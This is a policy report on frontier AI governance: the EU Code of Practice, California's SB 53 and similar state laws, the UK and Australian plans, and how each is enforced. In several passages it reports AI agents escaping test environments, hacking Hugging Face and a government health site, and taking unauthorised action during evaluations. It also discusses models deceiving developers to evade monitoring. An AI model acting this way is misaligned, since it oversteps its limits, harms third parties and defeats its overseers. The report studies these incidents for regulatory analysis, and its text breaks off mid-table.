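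A government waiver might also protect the companies less than it seems to. A federal agency can promise not to sue, but only Congress can reliably remove the risk of suits by private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers, who can recover three times their losses if they win.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that their bill had become part of the annual defence bill. Even if it passes, an exemption for sharing information wouldn't obviously cover an agreement to slow down.

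Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Zuckerberg doubts that coordination is necessary, because he thinks labs already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

### Would the authority protect its founders?

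In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate". According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the authority would become a barrier to entry and leave developers of open models with little say in the standards.

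Part of this worry is about cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that certifying a model costs $10 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on one certificate, while a company with $50 million would spend 20%. The founders could also write standards around methods they already use, or approve only auditors who work that way.

The authority's defenders can argue that it would cover only frontier models, whose developers already spend enormous sums. The working group didn't expect Meta or many open-model developers to be in the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough. A respected certificate might even help a newcomer, which would otherwise have to persuade each customer separately that its model is safe.

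This is a good answer to the point about cost, but it doesn't address control. The authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, so its founders might later lower them so that a smaller rival's models need evaluation too. Leaving Meta out could also let a well-funded competitor skip tests that the members have to run.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes two tests for government policy that are also useful for judging any other new arrangement. It should not put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage, and it should not concentrate power in a few companies. A private authority could fail either test, depending on whom it covers and who runs it. FINRA deals with the second problem partly by giving people from outside the industry a majority over industry members on its board. The AI companies could copy that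 rule without a new law. Smaller developers would also need a way to appeal, and fees that rise with revenue would lower their costs.

### The UK institute's plan for best practice

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a more public way to develop standards. AISI will work with developers and others to establish good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". The plan follows the British prime minister's September commitment to work toward principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely.

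AISI argues that capabilities have outpaced several company risk-management practices, and that risks now arise earlier, while a model is still in development. Many of the earlier commitments focus on what happens before a public release, but a model can break out of a test environment months before that.

In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two other US agencies, both focused on security, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour, confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government. The industry authority could adopt these practices instead of writing its own reporting rules.

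AISI has less reason than a group of developers to favour any one company, and it has three years of experience testing frontier models. But it "is not seeking to mandate requirements", and it can't force companies to let it test their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warns that its access depends on developers' goodwill and has been under threat. AISI may therefore find it hard to recommend a practice that the leading developers strongly dislike.

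AISI also has to improve its own practices. During one of its routine cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and has since tightened the security of its test environment, though it says more work is needed.

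## The European Union's code of practice

The European Union also has a voluntary code for frontier developers, but unlike the British plan, it is backed by law. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Signing the code is optional, but the Act applies to any company that offers these models in the EU. This is co-regulation, in which industry helps to write a code and a public authority uses it to judge compliance with the law.

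### How the code fits the Act

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Under Article 55, the developers of these models must:

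- evaluate them, including with adversarial tests that try to make them misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack

The Act leaves most of the details open, such as how many days count as undue delay. Independent experts wrote the code to fill such gaps, with comments from developers, campaigners and academics, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

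The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. But they don't get immunity, as the code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance.

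A company that doesn't sign has the same duties as one that does, and must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it could do this by comparing its own measures with the code's, so even a company that rejected the code can end up being measured against it. Signing may also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account.

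### The safety chapter, step by step

A signatory begins by writing a safety framework, as the companies had promised in Seoul. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the framework must contain. The company has to describe and justify its risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds, and the protections each tier would trigger. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

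The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. A company that notifies the Commission on 1 March has until 29 March, or until 22 March if it plans to release the model on 5 April. It must then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days.

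At least once a year, the company must check whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is still adequate. Every revision needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. Such a changelog would have made it easier to notice that Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise about ASL-4.

Next, the company identifies the risks of the particular model. Every signatory must consider four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm. It then analyses each risk by gathering general information, testing the model, working out how the harm could happen and estimating the risk. During development, the company also runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, such as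 a certain amount of training, and it continues monitoring after release.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, this must determine whether the company goes ahead with development, release and use. If the risks are too high, the company adds protections and starts the assessment again. The protections may be safety measures, such as filters on what users can ask, or security measures against the theft of model weights.

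This part of the code is closest to the Seoul text and has the same weakness, because the company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. But under the code, the company has to justify those criteria to an authority that can demand changes.

It does so mainly in a model report, which explains the test results, the protections and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have the report by the time of release, though it can allow a company acting in good faith to send an interim version and finish the full one up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months. The public gets only summaries of the frameworks and reports, which signatories publish only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

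The code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, which the Seoul text left optional. A company is exempt if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for evaluators and failed to find anyone qualified. The second exemption could become a loophole, since the company does the searching.

A company must send a first report on a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days. Companies must also watch the press and incident databases for problems with their models and give outsiders a clear way to report them.

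| Step | In the Seoul text? | New deadline | New document for the regulator | New outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Yes | Two weeks before release, or sooner | Unredacted framework | No |
| Identifying and analysing risks | Yes, in general terms | Full assessment before release | Part of the model report | Through external evaluation |
| Deciding whether risks are acceptable | Yes | Before release | Reasons in the model report | No |
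| Mitigations | Yes | No separate one | Part of the model report | No |
| Model report | No, only a general promise of transparency | By release, with a possible short delay | Yes | The AI Office can read it |
| External evaluation | Optional | Before release | Results in the model report | Yes, with two exceptions |
| Serious incidents | No | 2 to 15 days | Yes | No |

The code also covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study devoted to this one commitment, names four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. This resembles the internal team and board committee in the White House accord, but the company must also describe the arrangement in a document the regulator can read. The commitment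 needed a separate legal study more than a year after the code was published, which suggests that companies could reasonably have been unsure what it required.

### Who signed and who refused

The first list, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission's list in September 2026 was shorter:

| Position | Companies |
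|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Many of the 21 full signatories are small European firms that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters mainly for a few large developers. Nvidia, Apple, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not on the list, though a company's absence does not mean it has publicly refused to sign.

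When xAI announced its decision in July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. It called the copyright rules an overreach. xAI must now show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote the same month that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, also records Meta's concern that taking part could damage innovation in Europe.

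### Too soft or too strict?

Some critics think the industry weakened the code during drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in 2025 that the large developers had privileged access to the process. The drafts provide some evidence for this view. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included key performance indicators, which would have given outsiders something specific to check. Its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had none, and the drafters planned to take further comments at workshops for developers, among other channels. The second draft also required everyone to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the final code doesn't.

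Still, the order of events doesn't show who caused the changes, and some of them only reorganized the text. The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final chapter, but external evaluation, formerly a separate commitment, is now in an appendix that signatories still have to follow. Fixed indicators might also have gone out of date within a year. The final text instead requires every measure to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which the Commission can cite against a company that relies on a technicality.

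Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act is right on at least one point, since the firm requirement for testing by external experts comes from the code. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but doesn't mention outsiders, and the Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, nevertheless described external testing as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

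Signing is voluntary, but that only partly answers the objection, because a company that doesn't sign still has to persuade a regulator that has already endorsed the code. A better answer is that most of the code was familiar. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft with what leading developers had already adopted voluntarily. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents. The code also recognises other methods that achieve equal or better safety. Meta could therefore object to the deadlines and paperwork, but it would be harder for it to argue that the practices are unreasonable, especially since it promised several of them in Seoul.

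### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to request information and access to models for testing, require protections, and issue fines. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", or discussions with companies about how to improve, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, EUbusiness notes.

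Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission must first find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for failing to answer a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model.

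The Commission has also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build on other developers' models, and it can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people at the start of August. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate by the policy group Pour Demain that the office will need at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

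In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, writes that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal discussions.

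On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

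The reporting rules have a gap because the deadline for a first report runs from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. A company with poor monitoring may therefore have less to report than a careful one. The code tries to prevent this by requiring companies to track relevant information before an incident occurs, but the deadlines would have little effect unless the Commission enforced that duty.

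The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November and had issued no penalty by early December, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information", although some news outlets had called its earlier questions an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

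Campaigners wanted quick action. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind an open letter to the Commission, said that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). After four months, the Commission has asked many questions but imposed nothing. This pace is normal for a regulator that must defend its decisions in court, and President Trump's attacks on European fines for American companies give it another reason to prepare carefully.

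Any case over the break-ins will have to address the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

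The Act's wording partly supports each side. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as planned testing outside a laboratory, which doesn't fit an accidental escape well. On the other hand, Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the exemption would be much harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. Both companies also signed the code, under which signatories should manage risk during development too. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so if the Commission fines either company, the EU's courts may have to decide whether the Act covers a model that escapes before its release.

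## Laws that make developers publish and follow a framework

In the European Union, a regulator can tell a developer that its safety framework isn't good enough. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is lighter. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

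### What SB 53 requires

Only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, need a framework. But every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model above the Act's computing threshold, must report on new models and serious incidents. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million while considering the bill, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

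The Act concerns only "catastrophic risk", and the text in AGORA defines this narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would also have to contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
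- by evading the control of its developer or user

One of the ten topics a framework must address is how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The White House and Seoul pledges had no separate promise about risks from internal use.

The main duties are as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large developers | Review it at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
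| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | By the day of release |
| Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
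| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks.

Incident reports normally go to California's Office of Emergency Services, but few events qualify. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack would probably qualify only as the fourth kind. OpenAI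 could dispute both that the agents deceived it and that the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, so it may not have had to report one of the year's most serious AI incidents.

The Act protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job doesn't get these protections, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect them.

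A large developer that breaks the Act faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but nobody else can sue under the Act, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A customer, or a company that a model has hacked, would have to sue under another law.

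A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework. If finishing a promised test would delay a release and cost the developer $20 million, a single fine wouldn't deter it from skipping the test, even if it was certain to be caught. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted each of 30 days without the test as a separate violation, the maximum fine would rise to $30 million, which could deter the developer.

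### Companies write the rules they can break

SB 53 works mainly by making a company's own promises legally binding, so legislators don't have to decide which test or threshold is right. But a company that promises very little is unlikely to break those promises.

Two invented developers, Strict and Lax, show how a developer that breaks its framework can still do more testing than one that follows its own. Strict's framework promises that outside experts will spend 20 days before each release testing whether the model can help with biological weapons. Lax's framework promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". Strict falls behind schedule and ends its test after 15 days. Lax considers a test and decides against it.

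| | Strict | Lax |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 20 days of outside testing | To consider outside testing |
| Did | 15 days | None |
| Broke its framework? | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, if this is one violation | Nothing |

Only Strict broke the law, even though it tested its model far more thoroughly. Its lawyers would probably advise it to promise "a reasonable period" of testing next time.

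Some of the Act's requirements discourage weak frameworks. Lax has to publish its weak framework, where customers and journalists can read it, and Strict would have to publicly justify weakening its own. A company must also cover all ten topics, though the Act only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

The 30 days allowed for publishing a change could create another gap. Strict might cut its promise to 15 days on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new wording on 31 March. The Attorney General could argue that only the published version counts, but the Act's text isn't clear on this. The Act also lets companies weaken their promises openly. It was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but at most it would have required the company to publish the change and its reasons.

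California adopted this design after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have made large developers liable for catastrophic harms. Transformer reports that SB 53 at first included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them shortly before the bill's final stage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

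### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is the fullest study of SB 53 so far. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it on 10 November, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It observes that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented. Models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

The study presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, which should help legislators write better rules later. Government bodies are meant to verify the companies' claims.

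Enforcement is the weakest part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute supports this objection, because the Office of Emergency Services receives documents and reviews incident reports but has no power under the Act to inspect a company or test a model.

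Ziosi and co-authors partly agree. They want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think the state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They say it still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

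The study is mainly a guide to carrying out the law. One of its authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

There is still little official evidence about how companies have behaved. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents on 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblowers from the same date. The first summary could cover very few incidents if the narrow definition has kept most of the 2026 break-ins out of the reports.

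### Did OpenAI break its framework?

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating also required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

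OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

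OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company treated uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy in opposite ways. In the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High cyber capability but applied the rating because it could not rule that capability out. It also had no definitive test of autonomy, but concluded that the model lacked the ability because substitute tests and its own experts hadn't found it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

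SB 53 wouldn't necessarily excuse an honest mistake here, because its good-faith exception covers a company's statements about its risks and compliance, not a breach of the framework itself. But the Midas Project can't take the question to court. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action over this release appears to have followed. Fortune (2026) returned to the dispute in July, when the attack on Hugging Face raised new questions about the same safeguard.

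In September the Midas Project made a broader complaint, which Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports, citing Fortune. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which calls for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

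OpenAI denied any violation. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. The watchdog pointed out that the older framework has no separate category for loss of control, which the summer's incidents had made a prominent risk.

This dispute depends on which document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53. The Act requires a report on a new model to summarise the assessments made under that framework and their results. If the newer document counts, reports that omit its risk levels look incomplete, but if only the older one counts, OpenAI has a good defence. A company with two overlapping frameworks could point to whichever one it had followed, so regulators should make each company say which document is binding.

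California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that it failed to secure and monitor its tests, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

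Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only fines, which may partly explain why he turned to older laws. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

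OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI hasn't answered the office's detailed questions about the incidents. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

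### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Both require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, as California does. The most important difference is that Illinois also requires audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
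|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits start in 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |

New York is stricter in other ways. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law, she said developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one had occurred. The maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

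Few models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, wherever the company is based. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

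OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and said the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework". It released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, and designed it to match all three states' requirements. This somewhat supports the Midas Project's view that the law should enforce the newer document.

The Illinois audits should help with Strict's problem more than Lax's. An outside auditor will check each year whether a company complies, so breaches should be harder to hide. But if auditors check a company only against its own aims, as under the White House accord, they would find nothing wrong with Lax.

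### Who may audit a developer

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. The laws regulate who may carry out an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but don't require developers to have one.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they offer or conduct a "covered" audit, which assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. They must describe their methods and keep their audit reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. They must also turn down a job if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

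Read strictly, that last rule might apply to an auditor that depends on one developer for most of its income, a risk the White House accord doesn't rule out. But the rule can't sensibly forbid ordinary fees, so much will depend on how the state interprets it.

SB 813 adds voluntary audits. The state can approve "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety and risk. Companies don't have to hire one, but an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm.

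An audit of whether a company follows its SB 53 framework should fall within the definition of a covered audit, but an audit under the White House accord might not, because the accord isn't a law.

On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. It also convened a group of experts, whose recommendations he published on 18 November. The recommendations would change SB 53's basic approach, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prove that they can shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors.

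Under a minimum standard, Lax could no longer comply by promising almost nothing. The state would then need to know what makes a good test, which SB 53 let it leave to the companies. These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any new legislation will be up to the legislature and his successor.

### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI and seeks a single national policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect three weeks later. Congress could override SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it.

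Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI while telling the states to do nothing either. He thinks his law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees because the law lacks verification. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode all stricter state laws, developers would have one set of rules to follow, but Illinois's audit requirement would end before the first audit took place.

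Several bipartisan bills in Congress would go further than SB 53. According to Tam, their proposals include independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None of the bills had become law by late November 2026.

### Australia's plan after the Medicare incident

Australia is considering its own legal duties for AI developers after an OpenAI agent entered a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

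On 10 November the Australian government published the recommendations of its review of the incident and announced that it would legislate for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by an Australian law firm, sets out the plan. Frontier companies operating in the country would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
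- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The plan is closer to the European approach than to the Californian one, because a company might have to meet standards it didn't write. The government hasn't yet published a bill, a start date or a definition of a frontier company. It also hasn't explained how much access evaluators would get or what it means by "rapidly".

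Incident reporting may become the biggest difference from California. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents. Such a rule would probably have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 might not have.

A parliamentary committee had also recommended wider "limited use protections", which restrict how authorities can use information that a company volunteers about an incident in enforcement action against that company. The government agreed to explore something similar but left it out of the announced duties. Without such protection, a company may choose not to report a near miss because the report would give the regulator evidence against it. But if the protection is too broad, a company could disclose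 a serious failure mainly to make punishment harder.

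## Enforcing voluntary promises under existing law

None of the shared pledges carries its own penalty, and SB 53's fines are small for a large developer. But a company that breaks a safety promise may also break much older laws on consumer protection, investor protection, negligence and contract. California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The main federal case to watch is an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

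Suppose a hypothetical developer, Norwell, writes on its website on 1 March: "An external assessor will test every frontier model before we release it." It repeats the promise in April, when it first sells shares to the public. In June a rival launches a strong model, and Norwell responds by releasing one that no outsider has tested.

| Route | Who could act | What they would have to prove | What they could get |
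|---|---|---|---|
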